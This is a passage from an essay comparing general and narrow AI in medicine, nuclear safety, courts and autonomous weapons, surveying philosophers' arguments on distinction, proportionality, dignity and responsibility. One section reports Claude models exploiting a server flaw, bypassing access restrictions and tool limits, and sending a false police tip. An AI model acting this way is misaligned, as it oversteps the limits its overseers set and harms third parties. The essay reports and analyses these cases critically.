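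Neither the Swedish trial nor the MAI-DxO study compares a general system with the best narrow one on the same task. The Swedish trial compares radiologists with and without narrow software, and the MAI-DxO study compares a general model with individual doctors. A fair test would give the same mammograms to both kinds of system, or the same emergency patients to MAI-DxO and to a doctor with good narrow tools. The Swedish result shows that a narrow system is useful and the MAI-DxO result suggests that a general one is, but neither shows that general capability is necessary.

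The answer also depends on who else is available. A Boston hospital has many specialists it can use instead of MAI-DxO, while a rural clinic may have only one overworked clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a general-purpose OpenAI model check their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI took part in the study, which did not show that patients recovered better. Still, clinics like these are about as close as medicine comes to needing general capability, because they could not buy and learn a separate narrow program for every complaint.

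### Comparing general and specialised models directly

For mammograms, the direct evidence favours specialised systems. *Is ChatGPT-5 Ready for Mammogram VQA?* (2025) found that GPT-5 caught 63.5% of cancers in a public set of images and correctly cleared only 52.3% of the other cases. GPT-5 did worse than human experts and models tuned for the task. This evidence is already dated, and newer general models may have narrowed the gap.

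On medical questions posed in text, general models do better than specialised ones. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2025) compared three general models with two AI assistants sold to doctors, and the general models scored higher. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong et al., 2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. The medical versions did better in 12.1% of comparisons, worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest, so the extra medical training often seems not to have helped. But all these specialised models are themselves language models, so the studies provide little evidence about truly narrow software. Microsoft is trying the adapted approach again at a much larger scale. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes a frontier model for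 healthcare that the company is creating with the Mayo Clinic.

Protein design is a mixed case. Drug developers have mostly used specialised models to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target in the body. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 proposed the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to make. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of the 35 were for a single target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

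The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported a success rate of 19%, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) notes. The comparison is rough because the two projects shared only some of their targets. RFdiffusion also dates from 2023, and specialised tools have improved since. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates between 10% and 100%, depending on the target.

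An unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time on a computed test of fitting a protein around a required piece, compared with 27.8% for the specialised tool RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models have therefore caught up with a good specialised tool on part of the job. Specialised models also worked on the proteins that reached the laboratory, so the 10.9% doesn't show what a general model could achieve alone.

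### Reactors and courts

A nuclear reactor's protection system, whether built from software or wiring, has a very narrow job. In a common design, four sensors measure the same thing, such as coolant pressure, and the reactor shuts down when any two of them pass a limit. A single broken sensor therefore can't cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one. Engineers can write down every condition in advance, so a general model would add new ways to fail without any benefit.

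In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and coolant escaped. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed only that the closing signal had been sent. A narrow automatic system correctly started the emergency pumps, but the operators, despite their general intelligence, misread the situation and cut the flow back, and about half the core melted. A good general-purpose adviser might have noticed the leak, but regulators found simpler remedies: a direct reading of the valve's position, and procedures that tell operators how to respond to symptoms before they know the cause. Language models are useful at nuclear plants for searching large files of procedures and licences, where an engineer can check the document they retrieve.

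Predicting whether someone will commit another crime is a common high-stakes task in criminal justice. US courts have used a proprietary program called COMPAS for this, which can draw on 137 facts about a person. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did about as well, and so did people recruited online with little or no legal expertise. The limit seems to be how predictable people are, so there isn't much reason to think a general model would do much better.

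Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, drew a wider lesson from cases like this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). A black box is a model whose workings are secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Developers often add a second program to explain its decisions. Rudin argues that these explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a judge cannot trust it for one defendant in ten.

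Rudin also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and previous arrests, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. One such model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The model is roughly as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can check it by hand. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form after a parole board turned him down, but he couldn't show how much it had changed his score. Rudin concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

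Critics have mostly disputed that people need to see inside the model. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argued that good evidence that a treatment works matters more than an explanation, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Ghassemi and colleagues, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care* (2021), accept that explanations added afterwards are unreliable, but recommend thorough testing instead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), found in experiments that people who could see a simple model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

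The Swedish trial supports the critics. An X-ray isn't a table of meaningful facts, and radiologists did better with software whose inner workings they couldn't follow. Rudin's argument is stronger in the courts, where a comparable trial is hard to run because nobody finds out whether someone a judge keeps in jail would have offended if released.

General-purpose models do not easily meet either side's standard in this dispute. They are among the hardest models to interpret, so a hospital would have to rely on trials. But a trial tests a particular use, and a good result in checking clinic notes does not show that the model can choose a dose well.

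### What generality adds to the risk

When mammography software fails, it gives a wrong score or marks the wrong spot. A general-purpose agent can also do things nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes such actions by its model Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during testing or internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around tokens and fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

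Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

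The harm was small, but a safety engineer checking a medical assistant would probably not think to test whether it sends tips to the police. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to find a missing blood result and the record is locked. A clerk would probably ring the laboratory, but an agent that tends to work around restrictions might open the record through somebody else's account or order the test again.

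One can fairly blame autonomy and internet access for the harm here. A hospital can sensibly restrict a model to showing text to a doctor, so that it cannot send anything to the police, and the Nairobi clinics benefited from a model that only advised. But hospitals will also want agents that order tests, book appointments and message patients, because these save far more staff time, and hospitals will have to give them the access that made the false tip possible.

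### How the civilian case differs morally

A patient can usually accept or refuse a treatment and stands to benefit if it works, whereas someone who lives next to a military target has no such choice. The contrast is weaker in civilian work outside medicine. A defendant can't opt out of a risk score, and people who live near a nuclear plant don't each consent to its risks, so public rules and rights of appeal have to partly replace individual consent.

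Hospitals can also test software before they commit to using it. The Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, followed them for about two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. An army can't repeat a war to compare the results with different software. Medical regulators use such evidence to approve a product for a stated purpose, an approach that suits mammography software much better than general-purpose models.

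If a medical AI system does prevent errors, some patients will come to harm while a regulator waits for proof. The company that builds it can therefore argue, as a defence ministry can, that delay leads to deaths. But the company can test that claim in a few clinics and stop if it proves false.

Tumours do not change shape in response to detection software, whereas Russia changed the way it flew its drones to avoid detection. Critical infrastructure is closer to the military case than mammography is, because criminals attack hospitals and hostile states attack power grids. But a hospital has no rival that gains when its patients are misdiagnosed. Its patients also do not get sicker when another hospital buys a better system, so it can wait for the trial.

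## Whether a machine could rightly decide to kill

The interceptors that protect Ukrainian towns target drones with nobody on board, so they would kill someone only by mistake, for example by hitting a light aircraft. A weapon that targets soldiers kills people when it works properly, and many of its opponents think no machine should have the power to kill people, however few mistakes it makes.

For years they could add that computers did not understand what they were looking at. That is still a fair description of a missile seeker. It is less secure as a claim about general-purpose models, which can read a situation report and discuss what the law allows. But a machine that general can also do things its makers did not foresee, so critics can now argue as follows:

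1. Except in places with almost no civilians, a lawful attack takes judgement about people and their circumstances.
2. Narrow weapons lack that judgement.
3. A machine general enough to have it would be too unpredictable to arm.
4. So, outside those places, no machine should decide whom to attack.

Premise 3 leaves open how predictable is predictable enough. Armies already arm soldiers, who have general intelligence and surprise their officers fairly often.

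In *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, the Oxford theologian Nigel Biggar (2023) also divides military AI into narrow and general kinds. Narrow AI recognises and tracks targets of a given type. General AI also chooses the type, decides when to strike and learns from its errors. Israel's Harpy drone can strike without asking permission, but it is still narrow because its operator sets it to look for enemy radars and the drone chooses only which radar to hit. Biggar's general kind is both general and autonomous, and the dilemma concerns machines that are both.

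### Telling fighters from civilians

Suppose a town holds 10,000 people, 100 of them enemy fighters, and a classifier examines everyone. It classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly. It flags 99 of the 100 fighters, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

On a military base with 9,900 fighters and 100 civilian cooks and clerks, the same software would flag 9,801 fighters and one civilian. A 99% score therefore means little to a commander who doesn't know roughly how many fighters are in the area, and in a guerrilla war, often nobody knows. For 95% of the people flagged in the town to be fighters, the software can wrongly flag only about five civilians, or one in 1,900.

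A second check of the same quality would cut the list to about 98 fighters and one civilian, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. If a folded umbrella looks like a rifle in one camera's footage, it will probably look like one in another's.

The same arithmetic applies to soldiers, and a rifleman who judged everyone in town at a glance might be right less than 99% of the time. But soldiers can shout a warning, wait, or watch what somebody does next. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A programmer can build in some of that caution by making the software flag only the clearest cases, but it will then miss more fighters.

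Better recognition would not settle every case. The protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, so there is no list of visible features to look for. In many parts of the world, farmers carry rifles to guard animals or because it is customary. A classifier can correctly identify a rifle and still misjudge whether the farmer carrying it is a lawful target. Farmers are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in the fighting. That depends on what they are doing and why, which a picture may not show.

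The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives several more examples. A badly wounded soldier lying apart from the others is not a lawful target, but may look exactly like a soldier lying in ambush. A warship with a hole below the waterline, whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, may have the same radar image as a working one. Soldiers could carry "surrender beacons" to signal their surrender to a machine, but the wounded may be unable to switch them on, and an enemy could switch one on and keep shooting.

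One reply is that a bomb dropped from high altitude cannot accept a surrender either, and the law of war does not ban bombs for that reason. This is a good defence of an autonomous weapon used like a bomb, such as one that destroys artillery from a distance. It does not justify using a small armed drone to follow individual people through a building, because that drone does the work of infantry, who have to take prisoners.

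Sparrow opposes autonomous weapons but accepts that narrow ones may distinguish military targets from civilians well enough in some settings. Submarine warfare and air combat involve few civilians, and tanks and radars have distinctive signatures. Premise 1 does not apply in these settings, and a force does not need general intelligence to fight lawfully in them. Biggar is more cautious, because enemy soldiers can surrender even in a desert, and because attackers should not kill more of them than they need to.

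### Proportionality is not a measurement

The formula that allocated interceptors needed a value for each site, and a person could supply those values before the raid. The values for an attack are harder to set in advance. Suppose three civilians live beside a bridge. In the morning, an enemy tank column is an hour away from the bridge, and destroying the bridge might save a besieged city. By evening, the column has gone another way and the bridge carries only bread vans. Attacking the bridge would be proportionate in the morning but not in the evening, although a camera would show the same bridge and the same three people both times.

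Software can help estimate how many civilians an attack would harm, since engineers know roughly how far a blast of a given size throws fragments, and a surveillance drone can count people. Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on what else could achieve the same end, whether another chance will come, and how the enemy will respond. Even if all of this were known, there is no common unit for comparing the destruction of a bridge with the loss of three lives. Two conscientious officers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the attack is justified. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would decide, and it doesn't specify how to weigh military advantage against civilian deaths.

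Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, has suggested programming a weapon not to risk more than a certain number of civilian lives. Biggar calls this a very crude utilitarian reading of the principle of proportionality. Nobody can predict every set of circumstances, so no fixed number would make the weapon's attacks proportionate.

Armed forces do use numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The threshold determined who would make the judgement, and a strike expected to kill 29 civilians could still be unlawful. Commanders asked for approval more than 50 times and got it every time, which is a reason not to idealise human judgement.

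### Arkin's proposal

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accepts that these problems are hard but thinks critics hold machines to the wrong standard. In his view, a machine has to follow the law of war better than soldiers do, but it does not have to be perfect.

*The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an essay by Arkin, gives several reasons why a machine might rightly decide to kill. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. It feels no fear or anger. It may have better sensors, can combine reports faster, and does not have to stick to a first impression as people do under stress.

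Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 US Army mental health survey in Iraq. About one soldier or marine in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the admitted and observed war crimes "staggering" and concludes that a more moral robot is far more plausible than it first sounds. The survey is good evidence that soldiers fall well short of the law. But it measures attitudes and reported conduct, not how often soldiers shot the wrong person, so it doesn't provide an error rate to compare with a machine's.

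Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to keep a robot's attacks lawful. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it blocks the attack unless the rules of engagement call for it and no prohibition applies. It also looks for the option that does the least incidental harm. In one simulation it blocked an attack on fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. Philosopher Duncan MacIntosh goes further, arguing that robots could enforce the law without bias and that deploying them would perfect the rule of law.

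The governor needs other software to identify the people as fighters and the place as a cemetery. If that software mistakes the umbrella for a rifle, the governor will apply a correct rule to the wrong facts. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, makes this his main reply. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (Kahn, 2022) quotes him as saying that these weapons lack adequate vision for "separating combatants from civilians", especially in insurgencies, and for recognising the wounded, and that they lack the wider awareness of a situation needed to tell combatants from civilians.

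Arkin has also proposed letting a person watch the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow objects that relying on a link to a person loses the speed and resistance to jamming that made autonomy attractive. If the robot refers only doubtful cases to a person, it must first identify them, and that may take as much judgement as deciding them.

Much of the advantage Arkin describes comes from keeping soldiers out of danger, and a remotely piloted robot does that too. Its pilot is safe in another country, so it can hold its fire just as well. Biggar argues that such pilots are likely to show more restraint than troops in combat, since caution doesn't endanger them and their cameras may show them the target up close. A robot that decides for itself keeps some advantage when the link fails or when seconds matter, but has less in a slow patrol through a village, where frightened soldiers are most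 likely to kill civilians.

Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard. Beating the average does not excuse avoidable killing, since a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot defend it by saying that others kill three. But a commander who has to choose between two imperfect forces still has reason to choose the one that kills fewer civilians, and Sparrow's demand for perfection does not help with that choice. Some advocates say that civilians themselves would choose the machine, citing reports that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drones to the Pakistani army. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two dangers haven't consented to either.

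Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, would reject Arkin's robot even if it had a flawless record. Kahn quotes him as saying that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision" to take a life. This is a claim about who may decide, which Arkin's comparison of error rates does not address. It needs its own argument, and philosophers have offered several.

### Moral rules and moral reasons

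Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection that better technology could not remove. John Danaher's *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015) sets out their opening argument, which is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write that judgement down as a complete set of rules. They conclude that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because nobody can write it down that way.

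For the second step they rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. The armed farmer and the bridge are such cases. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, similarly argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them.

Danaher doubts the first step, because programmers can give a machine thousands of examples and let it work out its own principles, or perhaps one day copy a human brain in software. In 2015 this was a guess about the future. Current language models learn in broadly the first way, and nobody writes a complete list of rules to set their views on, say, the treatment of prisoners. It is an open question whether these models have moral judgement or only imitate it well, but we can no longer settle it by pointing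 out that the rules are impossible to write down.

Purves and colleagues have a second argument that does not depend on rules. They describe a man who hates everyone of a certain ethnicity and joins the army to kill them. The war is just, he kills only enemy combatants, and he never breaks the law. Most people would still think it wrong to send him. They would feel much the same about a sociopath who obeys the rules of war but has no sense of why they matter. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, except that it has no moral reasons at all. Purves and colleagues conclude that it is wrong in some way to let the weapon choose whom to kill, even when it chooses correctly. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) describes a related concern, that robots will lack capacities such as empathy that people need for moral decisions.

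A bullet doesn't act for reasons either, but Purves and colleagues can answer that only an autonomous weapon replaces the soldier's choice. That seems right for a weapon that searches a city but is less convincing for the Harpy, since an officer has already decided, for reasons, that enemy radars should be destroyed.

The example of the racist soldier is also doubtful evidence, because people may object to sending him for practical reasons. He might attack noncombatants when his officers aren't watching. If he were certain to attack only combatants, some unease would remain, but it might well be about his character. A combatant he lawfully shoots does not obviously have a complaint that he would lack if a kinder soldier had shot him.

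Danaher describes a choice between a soldier with sound moral judgement and a machine with none. The soldier picks a wrong target 20% of the time, because it is hard to see what is going on, and the machine does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would pick 15 more wrong targets despite acting for better reasons. Purves and colleagues argue that lacking moral reasons always counts against a weapon, though they do not say how much. They accept that a large enough difference in errors could outweigh this objection, so they do not defend an absolute ban.

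### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, brought a related objection to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013. Heyns argued that a person should deliberate before taking a life and bear the weight of having done so, and that machines have neither morality nor mortality. Sparrow gives the objection a fuller philosophical basis, drawing on Thomas Nagel's account of the rules of war:

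1. Even in war, a person may kill an enemy only in a way that respects the enemy as a human being.
2. Such respect requires a relationship between the two, in which one person considers whether the other may be attacked.
3. When an autonomous weapon picks its target, nobody considers this.
4. So killing with the weapon is disrespectful, however accurate it is.

Gunners have fired shells at people they could not see for more than a century. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know who is there, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the officer's decision to launch shows enough respect for the people killed, a decision to launch an autonomous weapon seems to as well. If it doesn't, the argument that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they kill also condemns a large part of modern warfare. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous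 Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a human or a machine does the killing. They suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human combatants, who cannot pass the privilege on to a machine. This distinguishes shells from autonomous weapons, but it relies on a hypothetical contract between soldiers, and soldiers who did negotiate one might care more about a weapon's accuracy than about whether a human controls it.

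Sparrow concedes that it may often be best to think of an autonomous weapon as a means by which a commander kills, but argues that some means are disrespectful because people widely understand them that way. Mutilating a dead enemy, for example, is a war crime even though it causes no pain. Surveys show strong hostility to robots that kill, and Sparrow takes this as evidence that using them expresses contempt for the people they kill. Sparrow supports a treaty on this basis, but admits that an argument from convention is weaker than critics might like.

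The argument that autonomous weapons are disrespectful is weaker partly because it depends on conventions, which change. If people get used to these weapons, the disrespect will fade, even though the machines will work as before. Popular disgust may also come from things that have little to do with respect, such as films about robots. Dean (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect*, argues that states can take account of these attitudes without a comprehensive ban.

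*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* points out that if dignity is an inviolable quality of every human being, no weapon can take it away. The charitable reading of the dignity objection is that a weapon treats people as if they had no dignity.

Kahn tries to make that reading precise with an example. A university sends an autonomous robot into a derelict building to kill the rats there. Few people would object to this, but many would object if the robot killed people, even if it were as accurate as a person, because it would be treating them like the rats. Kahn grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it supports a ban.

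Kahn considers an officer in a just war who has to capture a position. The only soldiers available will probably kill civilians, while a sophisticated autonomous weapon will reliably avoid doing so. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapon, and must use it if capturing the position would also prevent atrocities against civilians. In a last version, disciplined soldiers are also available, but the weapon is even better at sparing civilians, and Kahn thinks the officer must still choose it.

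To reach these results, Kahn divides dignity into two levels. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, badly damage a person's ability to direct their own life. Kahn counts failing to protect civilians among them. Expressing contempt for combatants who would be attacked anyway violates only non-basic dignity. Kahn gives near-absolute priority to preventing violations of basic dignity, and admits to asserting this ranking "rather dogmatically".

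The ranking is persuasive when the soldiers are bad, because a child they would have shot has a stronger complaint than a combatant whom one side or the other was going to attack. It is less persuasive when the soldiers are good, because near-absolute priority means that any improvement, even one civilian in a million, would oblige the officer to send the machine. Kahn's argument also depends on an imaginary weapon. Kahn accepts that existing weapons can violate the rule of distinction, and in that case the dignity of civilians counts against using them. The argument rebuts the case for a permanent ban based on dignity alone, but it does not justify using the weapons that states have now.

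### Systematic killing

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz challenge Arkin's assumption that a robot is safer because it does not panic or take revenge. Calm officials planned and carried out many of the worst killings in history, often by sorting people into categories and then targeting everyone in a category. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons fit this pattern because they turn people into data that match a profile and make it easy to process them in large numbers. In their view, this also damages the people who run the system, who come to treat killing as routine and exercise less moral judgement.

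Defenders can point out that a machine has no interest in massacre, and engineers could make it refuse to take part in one, but its owners can also change its settings. Past massacres needed many people to take part, and some of them refused, warned the victims or later gave evidence, an obstacle that an army of obedient machines would remove.

The objection covers more than autonomous weapons. An analyst who approves a name from Lavender's ranked list every few seconds is also taking part in systematic killing, even though a person formally makes each decision. If Renic and Schwarz are right, requiring human approval does not help much unless it slows the process or sometimes stops it.

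### Religious positions

The Catholic Church firmly opposes letting machines decide to kill. In 2024 Pope Francis told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV maintained this position in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Leo wrote that no one may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". According to the US Catholic bishops' conference, the encyclical also requires a clear chain of responsibility that leads to a human being.

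Leo went further on 30 October, in an address to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He said that machines are tools, not persons. Quoting the encyclical, he said they have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what responsibility means. He concluded that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight that is "effective, informed, and responsible" (English wording from Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). He urged states to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that states agreed there only to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is unsettled.

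Leo's claim that machines know nothing from the inside resembles the argument of Purves and colleagues, and people who don't share his theology can accept it. His conclusion is broader than theirs in one respect, because he warned that putting someone on a list of suspects can reduce them to a piece of data. His demand for informed oversight therefore covers targeting software like Lavender as well as weapons that fire by themselves. Secular officials have reached a similar position on weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, said jointly in August 2026 that the autonomous targeting of humans would cross "a moral red line".

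Biggar, also writing as a Christian, does not accept an absolute prohibition. Biggar expects a fully autonomous weapon to act imprudently and thinks the risk of disproportionate deaths would usually be too high. But Biggar also holds that a graver threat justifies greater risks, so launching such weapons may sometimes be right. Leaders would first have to consider the worst that could happen and be satisfied that they could bear it. If they could not, they should accept defeat and look for other ways to resist.

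A government in serious trouble will find it easy to use this permission and neglect its conditions. Biggar knows this and warns of wishful thinking about new technology. A flat prohibition is harder to abuse, but it also forbids the cases in which Biggar would be right, such as a last defence against an army that intends to kill everyone in a city.

### If the machine understood

General understanding would weaken some of these objections much more than others. A machine that understood speech and custom could recognize that a farmer was guarding sheep, or that a soldier was shouting that he surrendered. Such a machine is now plausible in principle, since the leading closed models mostly complied with the law of war in the WARBENCH tests. However, models small enough to run inside a weapon mostly did not.

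A general-purpose AI could also weigh the bridge against the three civilians by considering the same things as an officer, and might do so more carefully. Asaro's objection would remain, because the ability to judge well does not give a machine the authority to decide. The argument from moral reasons would also remain, unless the machine acted for reasons and did not just describe them well.

If a machine were a moral agent, the dignity argument would lose much of its force, since somebody would be considering whether the enemy may be attacked. But sending the machine to fight would then look rather like conscription. Purves and colleagues raise the possibility that people would have to hand over all their moral decisions to an excellent artificial judge, and wonder whether to pity it for the burden.

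A machine that makes its own moral judgements can disagree with its commander. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that any machine both generally intelligent and good would have to make such judgements, and that researchers have barely started on the problems this raises. An army would want the machine to refuse an order to massacre prisoners but not an order to hold a bridge. Biggar gives the example of Horatio Nelson, who broke the letter of Admiral Jervis's orders at the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797 but kept to their purpose, and was forgiven by Jervis. A commander who wants Nelson's judgement from a machine has to allow it to depart from instructions, and may learn only afterwards whether it understood their purpose. Unlike Nelson, Anthropic's Claude went against what people intended when it worked around restrictions on real websites.

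Armies accept this risk with soldiers, but soldiers differ from one another. If one in a thousand misreads an order, the other 999 can usually contain the damage, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all misread it at the same moment. An enemy can also lie to a machine that understands language. And people will want the machine to learn from its mistakes. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes that military robots should be able to interpret blame and respond to it, since they will sometimes err. This is sensible, but if a robot changes its conduct after each reprimand, its earlier test results become a less reliable guide to how it will behave.

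These are good reasons to accept premise 3 for present systems. They do not show that every general-purpose system must be too unpredictable to arm, and better training or testing could reduce that unpredictability.

An army could also avoid part of the dilemma by giving a general model only the power to stop an attack. A person would choose the target, a narrow seeker would find it, and the model would call the weapon off if it detected raised hands or a school bus. If the model behaved strangely, the usual result would be a missed shot rather than a dead civilian. The model would serve as a version of Arkin's governor with better perception, and a person would still make the decision to attack. But commanders might trust the check too much and send the weapon into streets where they would not have dared to send it before.

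## Responsibility and human control when a system is general

Some philosophers argue that a machine that learns can kill wrongly without leaving anyone to try or blame, and that this alone makes it wrong to use such a machine in war. By contrast, a court can try a soldier who shoots prisoners, and investigators can look for the manufacturer's mistake when a gun bursts and kills its crew.

### The responsibility gap

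Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its general form. People are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Ordinary machines fit this rule because they come with an operating manual, even if only an unwritten one. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. A learning machine does not fit the rule because its own rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer could have predicted this, so nobody had the control that blame requires.

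Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. The argument runs:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, as a rule, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
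2. The designers cannot answer for this attack, because they warned the buyer of the risk and could not predict what the machine would learn.
3. The commander cannot answer for it, because the orders did not determine the machine's choice.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because it cannot suffer, and so nobody can punish it.
5. So it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow means a strong kind of autonomy, in which a machine acts on something like its own beliefs and aims. On this view, a missile that merely finds its own way to a target raises no new problem. The closest human parallel is a child soldier, who makes real choices that no commander fully controls but is too young to be blamed for them.

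### Who could answer for the deaths

Sparrow defends premise 1 by saying that respect for enemies requires somebody to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives should be able to learn who did it and why. Armies would also have less reason to obey the law if nobody could be guilty of breaking it. These are good reasons to want someone answerable, but they may not outweigh the lives a machine would save if it killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

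Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue against premise 3 using Sparrow's own comparison to child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them kill, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is still responsible even though the children made some choices themselves. That case is easy because Kony wanted atrocities. Their example of a learner driver is closer to the situation of a well-meaning army. Someone who lets a learner drive alone is negligent and is responsible for the crash, whatever the learner was thinking.

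This reply works if the commander knew, or should have known, roughly how likely the weapon was to misbehave. The commander is then responsible for sending it, which was entirely the commander's choice. A general could also volunteer in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon does. That would remove the unfairness to the general, but victims' relatives want to know who did wrong, and the general may have done nothing wrong.

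In *Responsibility and War Machines*, Galliott (2015) holds that traditional notions of responsibility can deal with the supposed responsibility gap. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), Galliott adds that people often overstretch the conditions for responsibility. Designers know that a weapon may go wrong, so they cannot disclaim responsibility when it does. Manufacturers are also well placed to foresee harm, which gives them a duty to prevent it, and the governments that regulate them share that duty.

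Galliott is right that a warning to the buyer does not settle the matter, but knowing that a failure is theoretically possible is a very low bar. By that standard, a carmaker would be responsible for every brake failure. A fairer test is whether the designers could have foreseen this kind of failure and prevented it at reasonable cost. (Whether they should design weapons at all is a separate question.)

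Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can assign responsibility for autonomous weapons within the chain of command, which already distributes it among many people. But each person's share can become too small for a court to act on. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter prosecution collapsed.

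Critics have objected less to premise 4. An army could delete a model that caused a massacre, but few relatives of the dead would see this as punishment.

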